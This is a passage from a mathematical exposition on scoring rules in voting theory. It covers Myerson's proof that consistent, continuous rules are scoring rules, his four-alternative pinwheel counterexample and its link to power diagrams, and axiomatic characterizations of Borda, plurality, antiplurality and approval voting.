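We can see this by placing each ballot v at the point whose coordinates are its scores, and each alternative at the point with 1 on its own axis and 0 on the others. The squared distance between v and a is then 1 − 2s(a, v) plus the sum of the squared scores on v. That sum is the same for every alternative, so the alternative with the highest total score has the smallest sum of squared distances to the ballots, and is therefore closest to their average. In the approval example, the average ballot is (4/9, 5/9, 3/9). Its squared distances from a, b and c are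 59/81, 41/81 and 77/81, so b wins.

Zwicker's result does not require neutrality. Lahaie and Shah (2014), in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting*, attribute this choice mainly to Myerson's theorem, by which any consistent and neutral rule for choosing alternatives that meets a mild further condition must be a scoring rule.

### A balance for every pair

Young's proof counts how often each alternative holds each rank, but arbitrary ballots have no ranks. Myerson instead compares the alternatives two at a time, using the ballots themselves. This step, Proposition 3, uses consistency, continuity and the assumption that every alternative wins alone in some profile.

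For two alternatives a and b, consider all differences x − y, where x is a profile that elects only a and y is a profile that elects only b. No weighted average of these differences is zero. If one were, then, as in the proof for rankings, we could choose whole-number weights, and some sum of profiles that elect only a would equal some sum of profiles that elect only b. By consistency, that profile would elect only a and also only b, which is impossible.

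The separation theorem therefore supplies numbers t(a, b, v), not all zero, with one for each kind of ballot. Define the *balance* of a against b as

T(a, b, x) = the sum over all ballot types v of x(v) · t(a, b, v).

Then T(a, b, x) ≥ T(a, b, y) whenever a wins alone in x and b wins alone in y. The balance of b against a is the negative of the balance of a against b. Under approval voting, t(a, b, v) can be 1 for ballots that approve a but not b, −1 for ballots that approve b but not a, and 0 for the rest.

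An alternative wins exactly when none of its balances is negative. Myerson proves this in four steps.

1. Suppose a wins alone in x, and let y elect b alone. By continuity, nx + y elects a alone for large n. Comparing it with y gives n · T(a, b, x) ≥ 0, so the balance is not negative.
2. Suppose a wins in x, perhaps in a tie, and let p elect a alone. By consistency, nx + p elects a alone for every n, so n · T(a, b, x) + T(a, b, p) ≥ 0 for every n. This would fail for large n if T(a, b, x) were negative.
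3. Some profile gives a a positive balance against every rival. Choose a ballot w for which t(a, b, w) is not zero. For large n, the profiles np, np + w and np + 2w all elect a alone, so none has a negative balance. The three balances are different and equally spaced, so the middle one is positive. Adding one such profile for each rival gives the profile we want; call it p*.
4. Suppose none of a's balances in x is negative. In mx + p*, they are all positive, so by step 2 every rival loses. Somebody must win, so a wins alone for every m, and continuity puts a among the winners in x.

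Step 4 needs only the weak form of continuity that Brandl and Brandt use.

These balances are not yet a table of points. If they came from one, t(a, b, v) would equal s(a, v) − s(b, v), and the balances around any triangle of alternatives would cancel:

t(a, b, v) + t(b, c, v) + t(c, a, v) = 0.

The separation theorem determines each balance only up to a positive factor, and the factors for different pairs are independent. Sometimes no choice of factors makes the balances cancel, as in Myerson's example with four alternatives and three kinds of ballot.

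### Ties between any chosen alternatives

The proof of Proposition 2 uses neutrality to obtain the additional profiles that Myerson needs to join the balances. For any nonempty set of alternatives, some profile elects exactly that set and contains every kind of ballot at least once. The proof excludes the rule under which every alternative always wins, which is a scoring rule with all scores equal.

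We first need a profile with a single winner. Suppose the smallest choice set that the rule ever produces has at least two members, a and b. Some alternative c is outside it. Swapping a and c in its profile gives a profile that elects the same set with c in place of a. Both sets contain b, so by consistency the pooled profile elects exactly their overlap. The overlap doesn't include a, so it is smaller than the smallest choice set, which is impossible. The smallest choice set therefore has one member, and by neutrality every alternative is the sole winner at some profile.

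Next, we take a profile that elects a alone and make it symmetric. We add together the versions produced by all the relabellings that leave a in place, then add one ballot of each kind. The extra ballots on their own tie all the candidates, so the resulting profile, q(a), still elects a alone, and it treats all of a's rivals alike. We define q(b) and q(c) by swapping names.

To tie a and b, use q(a) + q(b). With three alternatives, the danger is that c might win there. Suppose it does. Then by neutrality b wins in q(a) + q(c). Now split q(a) + q(b) + q(c) in two ways:

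- into q(b) and q(a) + q(c), where b wins in both parts and wins alone in q(b), so the whole elects only b;
- into q(c) and q(a) + q(b), where c wins in both parts and wins alone in q(c), so the whole elects only c.

This is a contradiction, so c loses in q(a) + q(b), and by symmetry a and b tie. The same argument works for larger sets, one size at a time. Myerson's Proposition 2 assumes continuity, but this construction does not use it.

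### From balances to points

Proposition 4 combines the balances into one table. Write q(a, b) for q(a) + q(b), and so on for larger sets.

If a wins in x and b loses, then a's balance against b, T(a, b, x), is strictly positive. Both win in q(a, b), so the balance between them there is zero, and by consistency x + q(a, b) elects a alone. Let w be a ballot for which t(a, b, w) is not zero. Alter q(a, b) by adding or removing one copy of w, whichever lowers a's balance against b. Removal is possible because q(a, b) contains every kind of ballot. By continuity, n copies of x + q(a, b) combined with the altered q(a, b) still elect a alone for large n. The balance in this combined profile is n · T(a, b, x) minus the absolute value of t(a, b, w). It cannot be negative because a wins, so T(a, b, x) must be positive.

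The balances also cannot form a cycle around a tie. Suppose that for some list z, which may contain negative numbers of ballots, a had a positive balance against b, b against c, and c against a. We can choose whole numbers for z. Add z to many copies of q(a, b, c), where the balances among the three are zero. By continuity, all the winners must be among a, b and c, because a few extra ballots can only remove candidates from the set of tied winners. But each of the three has a negative balance against one of the others, so nobody wins, which is impossible. This step needs the part of continuity that covers ties.

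Linear programming duality turns the impossibility of a cycle into an equation. For any three lists of numbers, exactly one of the following holds: either some z makes all three balances positive, or there are weights α, β and γ, none negative and not all zero, such that

α · t(a, b, v) + β · t(b, c, v) + γ · t(c, a, v) = 0 for every kind of ballot v.

The two cannot both hold, since three positive numbers with such weights cannot add up to zero. The weights exist because there is no such z. Myerson derives them from a linear programme that has no feasible solution but whose dual has one, which makes the dual unbounded.

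All three weights are positive. If α were zero, for example, the balance of b against c would be a positive multiple of the balance of a against c. But in q(a, c), a and c tie and b loses, so the balance of a against c is zero and the balance of b against c is negative. Similar profiles rule out the other cases.

The only remaining task is to choose factors that work for all triples at once. Fix one alternative h and take the profile in which everyone except h ties. There, each other alternative a has a positive balance against h, which we call G(a). Define

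s(a, v) = t(a, h, v) / G(a), and s(h, v) = 0.

In this profile, the balance between any a and b other than h is zero, so the weights on t(b, h, v) and t(h, a, v) in the equation for a, b and h are in the ratio G(a) to G(b). Substituting the scores makes t(a, b, v) a positive multiple of s(a, v) − s(b, v). So a has no negative balance exactly when no rival has a higher total.

Approval voting with three alternatives illustrates the rescaling. Let h be c, and suppose the separation theorem gives a balance of a against c equal to three times their difference in approvals, and a balance of b against c equal to half their difference. In the profile with one ballot of each kind, plus one more for {a} and one more for {b}, a and b have 4 approvals each and c has 3, so G(a) = 3 and G(b) = 1/2.

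| Ballot | t(a, c, v) | t(b, c, v) | Scores of a, b, c | After adding 1 if the ballot approves c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 3 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| {b} | 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| {c} | −3 | −1/2 | −1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| {a, b} | 3 | 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| {a, c} | 0 | −1/2 | 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| {b, c} | −3 | 0 | −1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

Adding the same number to every score on a ballot never changes who wins, so the last two columns describe the same rule.

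### How the proof differs from Young's

In Young's proof, the rank counts reduce every comparison between two alternatives to the same small space, and neutrality means the same dividing line works for every pair. The points given to each rank are therefore the same for every pair from the start. Myerson's dividing surfaces lie in a space with one dimension for each kind of ballot and differ from pair to pair. Most of Proposition 4 consists of making them agree.

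Myerson's proof uses neutrality only to show that tied profiles exist, so the result also covers some rules that are not neutral. One example is plurality voting in which a first place for a counts twice. This rule can tie any set of alternatives. For instance, if a has two first places, b has four and c has one, then a and b tie for the win. Proposition 4 applies to this rule, although Young's theorem does not. The ties are sufficient but not necessary, since Myerson gives a scoring rule with irrational weights that never ties some of its alternatives.

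The two proofs also use continuity differently. Young needs it only at the end, to rule out further lists of points that break ties, so without it his argument still yields composite scoring rules. Myerson uses continuity both to construct the balances and to rule out cycles, so his proof does not yield a weaker theorem without it. Pivato proved such a theorem using a different representation, in which scores need not be real numbers.

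Because Myerson's theorem applies to any kind of ballot, later authors can use it as a lemma. *Voting with Partial Orders* uses it this way for ballots that leave some alternatives unranked against each other. The theorem gives a table of points, and the proof then only has to show that the points depend on an alternative's position in the ballot. The paper calls its characterisation "ultimately not unexpected", since similar theorems hold in many other settings.

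### Nonreversal

Myerson's strategic argument for consistency rests on nonreversal, a condition that should help a bloc of voters plan without knowing how others will vote. Suppose the bloc switches from one set of ballots to another while the other voters' ballots stay fixed. The switch *supports* b against a if a wins before it and b wins after it. Nonreversal requires that if the same switch supports b against a for some ballots of the other voters, and a against b for different ones, then a and b both win before and after the switch in both cases.

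Consistency implies nonreversal, and the proof is short. Let the other voters cast x in one setting and y in the other, and suppose a wins in x + u and y + w, while b wins in x + w and y + u. Both pairs of profiles have the same sum:

(x + u) + (y + w) = (x + w) + (y + u).

Since a wins in both profiles on the left and b wins in both on the right, a and b both win in this sum by consistency. Every winner of the sum also wins in all four profiles, so a and b win in all four, as nonreversal requires.

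Myerson's Proposition 1 gives the converse, that nonreversal implies consistency if all alternatives tie when nobody votes. Under that condition the two axioms are equivalent, so nonreversal is not a weaker assumption. It could still be a better justification if the worry about planning supported the whole axiom.

A bloc's need to plan supports nonreversal but not the condition on the empty electorate. Consider an election between a and b in which a starts with ten extra votes. A bloc always knows which alternative its ballots help, and the rule satisfies nonreversal. But the rule violates consistency, because if b leads by six votes in each of two groups, each group elects a, while together they elect b, who leads by twelve. Only the condition on the empty electorate excludes this rule, because a wins when nobody votes. Neutrality implies that condition, but the reason for neutrality is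 fairness between alternatives.

The gap is clearer in a neutral variant, where a and b tie unless one of them leads by more than ten votes. Extra votes for a can never help b, so planning is again easy. But this rule violates nonreversal as Myerson defines it. If six voters for a join an empty electorate, both alternatives win before and after. If they join six others who have voted for a, the result changes from a tie to a win for a alone. Under the formal definition, the unchanged tie counts as support for b against a, so the two cases together violate nonreversal, even though no bloc would be misled. The rule also violates homogeneity, which is a separate reason to reject it.

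Some familiar rules do reverse in the way Myerson has in mind. Copeland's method elects the alternatives that win the most head-to-head contests. Suppose one voter switches from bac to cab:

| Ballots of the other voters | Winners if the voter casts bac | Winners if the voter casts cab |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bac | b | a |
| abc, abc, bca, cab | a | a, b, c |

With two other voters, b has a majority over a before the switch, and a has a majority over b after it. With four others, a beats both rivals before the switch. Afterwards c beats a by three votes to two, while a still beats b and b still beats c, so all three tie. The switch helps a against b in the first case but brings b level with a in the second, although the voter has moved a above b on the ballot.

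A supporter of Copeland's method can reply that this is not a defect. In the larger electorate, the switch hurt a only by helping c, and b gained because a was no longer unbeaten. Calling this a defect assumes that a switch should affect the choice between a and b in the same direction regardless of c's standing, and that assumption is close to what consistency requires.

Nonreversal also does not make planning easy, because it concerns only two alternatives at a time. Under plurality voting, a bloc that prefers c to b and b to a gains by moving its votes from c to b if the close race is between a and b, but loses if it is between b and c. The voters with utilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for b face the same difficulty under approval voting, where the best ballot also depends on which races are close. Myerson claims only that nonreversal keeps such complications "within some bound". On that reading,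 nonreversal is an independent reason to avoid reversals like Copeland's, but not to accept everything that consistency requires.

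## Consistent rules that no set of scores can produce

Myerson's pairwise balances follow from consistency and continuity if every alternative is the sole winner in some profile. To combine the balances into a single table of points, he also needed extra tied profiles, which he got from neutrality. His article includes a consistent and continuous rule that lacks these profiles and that no table of points can produce.

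### Red, yellow and blue ballots

The rule has four alternatives, 1 to 4, and each voter casts a red, yellow or blue ballot. Myerson gives these balances:

| Contest | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 against 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 against 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 against 1 | −1 | −9 | 23 |
| 4 against 2 | 23 | −1 | −9 |
| 4 against 3 | −9 | 23 | −1 |

An alternative wins if none of its balances is negative. With six red ballots, three yellow and one blue, alternative 1 leads alternative 2 by 11, alternative 3 by 1 and alternative 4 by 10, so it wins alone. With one ballot of each colour, alternative 4 leads each of the others by 13, so it wins alone.

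Only the shares of the three colours matter, so we can draw each electorate as a point in a triangle whose corners are the all-red, all-yellow and all-blue electorates. Alternative 4 wins in a smaller triangle in the middle, covering about a fifth of the area. Its corners, as shares of red, yellow and blue, are (5/8, 1/4, 1/8), (1/8, 5/8, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/8, 5/8). Straight lines join these points, in that order, to the all-red, all-yellow and all-blue corners of the larger triangle, dividing the rest of it into three four-sided pieces. Alternative 1 wins in the piece along the red–yellow side, 2 in the piece along the yellow–blue side and 3 in the piece along the blue–red side.

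The three lines all pass the centre on the same side, like the blades of a pinwheel, so the three outer alternatives beat one another in a cycle near the centre. With equal numbers of each colour, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. The election still has a winner, because 4 beats all three wherever the cycle occurs.

To show the rule is consistent, suppose that a wins in both x and y. None of its balances is negative in either, so none is negative in x + y, and a wins there too. Let b be another winner in x + y. Then a and b are level in x + y, and since a does not trail b in x or in y, they are level in both. So b wins in both x and y, provided that any alternative level with a winner also wins.

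Some sets of balances lack this last property. For example, suppose a is always level with b and with c, and b's balance against c is the number of red ballots minus the number of yellow ones. A red ballot alone elects a and b, and a yellow ballot alone elects a and c. Together they elect all three, but consistency requires that only a be elected. Myerson's rule has the property because the line on which two alternatives are level touches their regions only along their shared edge.

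The rule is also continuous, since a losing alternative has a negative balance and enough copies of the profile make that deficit as large as we like. The rule is not neutral. Relabelling the colours leaves the profile with one ballot of each colour unchanged, so neutrality would require a four-way tie there, which the rule does not produce.

### Why no scores fit

Suppose some table of points produced the rule. The total for 2 minus the total for 1 would then be zero wherever 1 and 2 tie. They tie at one yellow ballot, so a yellow ballot adds nothing to the difference. They also tie at one red, five yellow and two blue ballots, so a red ballot subtracts twice what a blue ballot adds. Red, yellow and blue ballots therefore contribute −2λ, 0 and λ to the difference, respectively, and λ is positive because one yellow and one blue ballot elect 2 alone.

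Similarly, the total for 3 minus the total for 2 is a positive multiple μ of (1, −2, 0), and the total for 1 minus the total for 3 is a positive multiple ν of (0, 1, −2). The three differences must add up to zero in every profile, because each total is added once and subtracted once. But with one ballot of each colour they add up to −λ − μ − ν, which is negative.

The contradiction involves only alternatives 1, 2 and 3, as Myerson shows by removing 4. Deleting an alternative from a table of points leaves a scoring rule for the others, which has a winner for every mix of votes. But if we extend the lines between the outer regions into the middle, 1 can win only in the triangle with corners at all-red, all-yellow and (1/7, 4/7, 2/7). The centre lies outside this triangle and the corresponding triangles for 2 and 3, so none of the three can win there.

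### Which winning regions come from scores

Under a scoring rule, each alternative's average score per voter is a linear function of the ballot shares. If alternative 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, then 1 ties with 3. So with three kinds of ballot, the three lines along which two of any three alternatives tie must meet at one point or be parallel. Under Myerson's rule, the lines cross at three separate points, and the cycle occurs in the small triangle between them.

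The lines meet under a slightly different rule. Each blue ballot takes 6 points from alternative 1, each red ballot takes 6 from 2, each yellow ballot takes 6 from 3, and every ballot takes 1 point from 4. Alternative 4 then wins if every colour has at least a sixth of the ballots. The picture still has a central triangle and three outer pieces in the same places, but the three lines between the outer pieces, if extended, now all pass through the centre, where 1, 2 and 3 have equal scores.

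Consistency requires more than convex regions. Suppose c wins if at least half the ballots are blue. If at most half are blue, a wins when red has at least as many ballots as yellow, and b wins when yellow has at least as many as red. The three regions are convex and cover the triangle, but the rule is not consistent. One red and one blue ballot elect a and c, and two yellow and two blue ballots elect b and c. Consistency requires all six together to elect c alone, but they elect b and c.

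Cervone and Zwicker (2009), in *Convex Decompositions*, worked out which arrangements pass. They studied ways of cutting a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, into closed convex regions, and proved that four descriptions pick out the same class. One is a strong form of convexity tied to consistency. The others are more visual:

- any two regions that meet do so in a face of both;
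- a flat surface separates any two regions neatly, touching them only where they overlap;
- any straight line cuts the regions in intervals, and any two of these are identical, disjoint or in contact only at endpoints.

The rule with the half-blue threshold fails on the line where exactly half the ballots are blue, because all of that line belongs to c and only part of it to a. Myerson's rule passes all these tests. Cervone and Zwicker also show that assigning each point to the nearest of several fixed points produces a strictly smaller class of divisions.

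Scoring rules lie between the two. By the theorem of Zwicker, a table of points amounts to choosing the alternative nearest to the average ballot, but the alternatives may stand outside the plane in which the average ballots lie. An alternative's height above that plane adds a fixed amount to its squared distance from every point in the plane. Geometers call the resulting division a *power diagram*, in which each point goes to the site with the smallest squared distance after a fixed adjustment for that site. (Zwicker called the rules that tables of points generate "generalized scoring rules". That name has since come to denote a different family, so Lahaie and Shah call them matrix scoring rules.)

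*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2018) gives a practical test that uses a linear programme. The programme assigns an unknown positive factor to each boundary between neighbouring regions and checks whether some choice of factors turns all the boundaries into differences of scores. For Myerson's rule, the red entries require the factor for 3 against 2 to be twice that for 2 against 1. The yellow entries require the factor for 1 against 3 to be twice that for 3 against 2, and the blue entries require the factor for 2 against 1 to be twice that for 1 against 3. Together, these requirements make each factor eight times itself, which is impossible for a positive number, so no set of scores produces the rule.

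The test was designed for a problem outside voting. Suppose someone pays a forecaster an amount that depends on the forecaster's report and on whether it turns out sunny, rainy or snowy. A forecaster who maximizes expected payment chooses reports the way a scoring rule chooses winners, with probabilities in place of ballot shares. So payments can elicit truthful answers to a question only if the sets of beliefs that call for each answer form a power diagram. Myerson's triangle describes a question with four possible answers for which no payments can elicit the truth.

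Such rules also exist with four kinds of ballot. If we add to Myerson's rule a green ballot that counts for nothing, any table of points for the new rule would also work for the old one, so the new rule has no such table either. Borgwardt and Frongillo mention a classical result that in three or more dimensions, every *simple* division of the whole space, in which no more regions meet at a corner than necessary, is a power diagram. That guarantee fails here because ballot shares fill only part of the space.

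### Scores without neutrality

Scoring rules need not be neutral, and Myerson's rule with irrational weights shows that they can also lack the tied profiles his proof depends on. Each voter names one of three alternatives, and a vote is worth 1 point for alternative 1, √2 for alternative 2 and √3 for alternative 3. Five votes for 2 beat seven votes for 1, about 7.07 points to 7, but twelve votes for 2 lose to seventeen for 1. The rule is not neutral, since one vote for each alternative elects 3.

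A tie between 1 and 2 would require 1 to have √2 times as many votes as 2, which is impossible unless both have zero. The same holds for the other pairs, so no election with at least one voter ends in a tie. The three lines meet at shares of about 0.438, 0.310 and 0.253, but no electorate has exactly these shares because they are irrational.

A rule can lose the ties even without irrational points. In the rule where ballots take points away, the points are whole numbers, but 1, 2 and 3 are level only when the colours have equal shares, and then 4 wins. So no profile elects exactly those three. For scores to produce a rule, its boundaries must fit together, and Myerson's ties are one convenient way of guaranteeing that.

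Zwicker replaced neutrality with *connectedness*, a strong form of continuity. It implies a discrete analogue of the intermediate value theorem, roughly that an electorate can't shift from one outcome to another without passing through a tie. He proved that the consistent and connected rules are the *rational mean neat rules*, in which the average ballot determines the outcome and flat surfaces neatly separate the regions for different outcomes. This class differs slightly from the scoring rules. It includes pinwheels like Myerson's but seems to exclude his rule with irrational weights, which never ties.

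### Balances and scores that are not real numbers

Pivato dropped both neutrality and continuity and proved that a rule is consistent if and only if it is a balance rule. Without continuity, the balances can't always be real numbers. If candidate a leads candidate b by a positive real number in some collection of ballots, then enough copies of that collection outweigh any other ballots. A composite scoring rule that needs its second list of points violates this condition.

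As in Young's example, lists of numbers compared lexicographically can represent such a rule. The proof that scoring rules are consistent uses only addition and comparison of totals, so it also applies to these lists and to any linearly ordered abelian group. A composite scoring rule with k lists of points is therefore a single scoring rule whose scores are lists of length k.

This also repairs the rule with the half-blue threshold. Let c win alone when exactly half the ballots are blue, instead of sharing the victory. The rule is then consistent but no longer continuous, since one red ballot can tip any evenly split electorate away from c. These scores produce it:

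| Ballot | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Yellow | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

The first entries compare the number of blue ballots with the number of red and yellow ballots combined. If these numbers are equal, c's second entry is twice the number of blue ballots, which is more than a's or b's second entry can be.

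Pivato's theorem that consistent rules have scores of this general kind still needs its form of neutrality, because even these scores can't produce Myerson's pinwheel. The argument against real-number scores uses only addition and comparison, so it also applies to an ordered group, where three positive elements can't add up to zero.

Extra numbers are also needed when a group votes on logically connected propositions and the majorities contradict one another. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (2013) characterizes the rules that trade off majorities of different sizes by adding up values, and finds that in general these values must be hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small and infinitely large ones.

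### Myerson's transitivity axiom

Myerson hoped to obtain ordinary scores without neutrality by strengthening nonreversal into a *transitivity* axiom, which extends the condition to cycles of three alternatives. Suppose that, depending on the other voters' ballots, a bloc's switch can support i against h, j against i, or h against j. Then in each case, the two alternatives compared must both win before and after the switch.

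Every scoring rule satisfies the axiom. A switch that supports i against h can't reduce i's total relative to h's. The three changes in relative totals add up to zero, so all of them are zero, and each pair was level throughout. The pinwheel violates the axiom, as Myerson shows with a bloc that goes from abstaining to casting three ballots of each colour:

| Other voters (red, yellow, blue) | Winner if the bloc abstains | Winner if the bloc votes |
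|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 100) | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 100, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (100, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

The axiom is not sufficient in general for a rule to have scores, because a pinwheel with four blades satisfies it but has none. Myerson did not know whether the axiom was sufficient, and the later literature does not seem to have settled the question.

Let voters cast ballots marked east, north, west or south, and let the alternatives be E, N, W, S and a centre C. Write X for three times the number of east ballots minus west ballots, Y for three times the number of north ballots minus south ballots, and T for the number of all ballots. The balances are:

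| Contest | Balance |
|---|---|
| E against N | 2X − Y − T |
| N against W | X + 2Y − T |
| W against S | −2X + Y − T |
| S against E | −X − 2Y − T |
| E, N, W and S against C | X − T, Y − T, −X − T and −Y − T |
| E against W, and N against S | X, and Y |

If we plot each electorate at the point (X/T, Y/T), C wins in a square around the origin, and four slanted lines from its corners separate the other regions. Any alternative tied with a winner also wins, so the rule is consistent, and it is continuous for the same reason as before. No set of scores can produce this rule, because the score differences for the four contests in the upper rows would be positive multiples of these balances and have to add up to zero, but all four are negative when there is one ballot of each kind.

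To check transitivity, let a switch change X, Y and T by x, y and t. If the switch supports one neighbour against another, the corresponding balance can't fall. If that balance stays the same, both alternatives win before and after. If the switch supports E against W, then −X was at least T before and X is at least T after. So x is at least the sum of the old and new values of T, which is at least |t|, and x can be zero only if nobody votes both before and after. This leaves three kinds of cycle to exclude.

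- **C, E and N.** The balance of E against N, the balance of N against C and twice the balance of C against E add up to zero. If none of them falls, none changes.
- **C, E and W.** If the switch supports C against E and W against C, then x ≤ −|t|. If it also supports E against W, then x ≥ |t|, so x = 0.
- **E, N and W.** If the switch supports N against E and W against N, then y + t − 2x ≥ 0 and t − x − 2y ≥ 0. Twice the former plus the latter gives 5x ≤ 3t. With x ≥ |t|, this again forces x = 0.

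When x = 0 in the last two cases, the bloc casts no ballots under either plan, so the switch changes nothing. Reversing the signs covers cycles in the opposite direction, and rotating the compass covers the other trios.

The failure appears only with four alternatives. Five east ballots and six north ballots elect E, but adding one ballot of each of the four kinds makes N the winner. In the rotated electorates, the same four extra ballots move the win from N to W, from W to S and from S to E. A sufficient axiom would therefore have to cover cycles of more than three alternatives. It is a further question whether covering cycles of every length would be enough.

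## Adding one more axiom: Borda, plurality and approval voting

For ranked ballots, symmetry and consistency leave only the scoring rules, but there are infinitely many of them. Merlin describes how later authors singled out particular rules by keeping Young's axioms, adding one or two more, and looking for a small election in which every other scoring rule violates an added axiom.

If the new axiom requires some alternatives to tie in that election, every list of points must give them equal totals, because any list that separated them would break the tie. Such an axiom also excludes unwanted tie-breakers, so the theorem doesn't need continuity. An axiom that only requires some alternative to win outright constrains the lists less, and a composite rule may still satisfy it.

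### Borda's count

In 1974, a year before his general theorem, Young proved that Borda's count is the only neutral, consistent and faithful rule with the *cancellation* property. Cancellation requires that if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the alternatives win. Borda's count has this property because a ballot gives an alternative one point for each rival ranked below it, so the alternative's total is the number of votes it receives across all its head-to-head contests. If n voters split evenly in every contest among m alternatives, each alternative has n(m − 1)/2 points, so they all win.

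To prove the converse for three alternatives, let one voter submit abc and another cba. Every contest ends one vote to one, so a, b and c must all win. Alternatives a and c each have s₁ + s₃ points and b has 2s₂, so

s₁ − s₂ = s₂ − s₃

on every list of points. A list with equal steps is constant, equivalent to Borda's or equivalent to Borda's in reverse. If every list were constant, everyone would always win. If the first list that is not constant were reversed, a lone voter's last choice would win. Faithfulness excludes both cases, so that list is Borda's. Later lists also have equal steps, so they cannot separate alternatives with equal Borda totals.

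With four alternatives, a pair of opposite rankings is not enough. The list (10, 9, 1, 0) also gives every alternative 10 points from such a pair. The following four ballots exclude it:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on abcd | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank on cbad | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rank on dbca | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rank on dacb | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Every pairwise contest ends two votes to two, so all four alternatives must tie. Equal totals for a and b give s₁ + s₃ = 2s₂, and equal totals for a and c give s₂ + s₄ = 2s₃, so the steps between consecutive scores are all equal. For a longer list, a, b and c can take any three consecutive ranks on the first two ballots, with the other alternatives in a fixed order around them. The last two ballots reverse the order of those other alternatives. Equal totals for a and b again make the two steps between the three ranks equal.

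Young did not have to assume anonymity, because cancellation and consistency imply it. Suppose two separate groups p and p′ cast the same ballots, and a third group q casts the reverse of each. Every head-to-head contest is tied in p + q, so by cancellation every candidate wins there, and by consistency p + q + p′ elects the winners in p′. Every contest is also tied in q + p′, so p + q + p′ elects the winners in p. The two groups therefore have the same winners. The same argument works if p and p′ cast different ballots but have the same margin in every head-to-head contest, so under Young's axioms only these margins can affect the result.

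### Plurality and antiplurality

Richelson's 1978 characterization of plurality voting uses the *reduction* axiom. If every voter prefers a to b, removing b must not change the winners, so the rule must be defined for every set of alternatives. The axiom implies faithfulness, because we can remove a lone voter's other alternatives one by one until only the favourite remains.

Suppose one voter submits abc and another cab. Both prefer a to b. Without b, the ballots are ac and ca, which must produce a tie, so a and c must also tie when b is present. Their totals are s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + s₃, so s₂ = s₃ on every list. Only first places therefore count, and faithfulness ensures that they count in an alternative's favour. With more alternatives, suppose one voter ranks c first and a second, and the other ranks a first and c in any lower place. Both prefer a to every alternative except c, so the same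 comparison shows that all ranks below the first have equal scores.

Richelson also assumed continuity, but Ching showed in 1996 that this was unnecessary. Lepelley's 1992 characterization does need continuity. Its added condition is that an alternative ranked first by more than half the voters must win alone. Borda's count violates this when three voters submit abc and two submit bca, since a gets 6 points and b gets 7. More generally, suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place t and a third place 0. With n + 1 abc ballots and n bca ballots, a has n + 1 points and b has n + t(n + 1), so b overtakes a for large n if t is positive. If t is negative, b overtakes a for large n with n + 1 acb ballots and n bac ballots. Without continuity, plurality voting with ties broken by second places also satisfies Lepelley's condition, because an alternative with a majority of first places is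 never tied.

Barberà and Dutta characterized antiplurality in 1982 using *top invariance*, under which a voter who only reorders the alternatives above a winner cannot make that winner lose. Suppose there is one voter for each of the six rankings of a, b and c, so that all three alternatives win, and the abc voter switches to bac. Alternative c is still last on that ballot, so it must still win. But the switch moves s₁ − s₂ points from a to b, so if these scores differed, a or b would move ahead of c. Hence s₁ = s₂ on every list. Merlin and Naeve obtained plurality from the mirror-image condition, which concerns reordering below a winner.

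Both theorems also assume monotonicity, which excludes the reversed rules. In Merlin's statement, monotonicity means that a winner who moves up on a ballot still wins. The rule under which everyone always wins satisfies this and all the other conditions, so the theorems need another assumption to exclude it. *Voting with Partial Orders* describes a stronger version of monotonicity, in which a winner who moves up must then win alone, but plurality violates it. Under plurality, a and b tie on the ballots abc and bca, and changing the second to bac moves a up without breaking the tie.

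Plurality can be extended in more than one way when voters may leave some alternatives uncompared. In an example from the same paper, a user prefers Instagram to Facebook and Facebook to TikTok, prefers Gmail to Yahoo, and does not compare Uber with anything. Instagram, Gmail and Uber are all top alternatives, because the user prefers nothing to them. One extension of plurality gives each of them a point. Another gives each a point for every app below it, so Instagram gets 2, Gmail 1 and Uber none. The paper's axioms characterize the whole class of such extensions.

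### Approval voting

Two further conditions, added to consistency, characterize approval voting among rules that use approval ballots. Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, states them as follows:

- faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the winners are exactly the alternatives that voter approves;
- cancellation: if all alternatives have the same number of approvals, they all win.

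Fishburn proved this in 1978 with the additional assumption of neutrality, and Alós-Ferrer removed that assumption in 2006. The proof is short enough to show on an example. Take the nine voters from the earlier comparison of approval voting with divided votes, and set two other groups beside them:

| Group | Ballots | Approvals of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Original | four {a}, two {b}, three {b, c} | 4, 5, 3 |
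| Opposite | four {b, c}, two {a, c}, three {a} | 5, 4, 6 |
| Nested | three {a, b, c}, one {a, b}, one {b} | 4, 5, 3 |

Each voter in the opposite group approves exactly the alternatives that one original voter leaves out. The original and opposite groups together give every alternative 9 approvals, so by cancellation every alternative wins. The same is true of the opposite and nested groups together. When all three groups are combined, consistency implies that the winners are those of the nested group and also those of the original group, so the two groups have the same winners.

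By faithfulness, the ballots in the nested group, each taken on its own, elect {a, b, c}, {a, b} and {b}. Only b is in all three sets, so by consistency the group elects b alone. Any profile has a nested version whose smallest ballot contains exactly the alternatives with the most approvals, so the same steps prove the theorem in general. Neutrality is unnecessary because these steps never rename an alternative.

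Nathan reports a second theorem that replaces cancellation with *disjoint equality*, which requires that when there are only two voters and they approve no alternative in common, every alternative that either approves is elected. The rule that splits each voter's one point equally among the alternatives they approve violates both cancellation and disjoint equality. For example, if one voter approves only a and the other approves only b and c, it elects a alone.

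In *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022), Brandl and Peters give eight characterizations of approval voting for voters who divide the alternatives into good and bad. All eight use consistency. The other axioms include strategy-proofness, agreement with majority opinions, and conditions on near-identical or inferior alternatives.

### Borda's count from a weaker form of consistency

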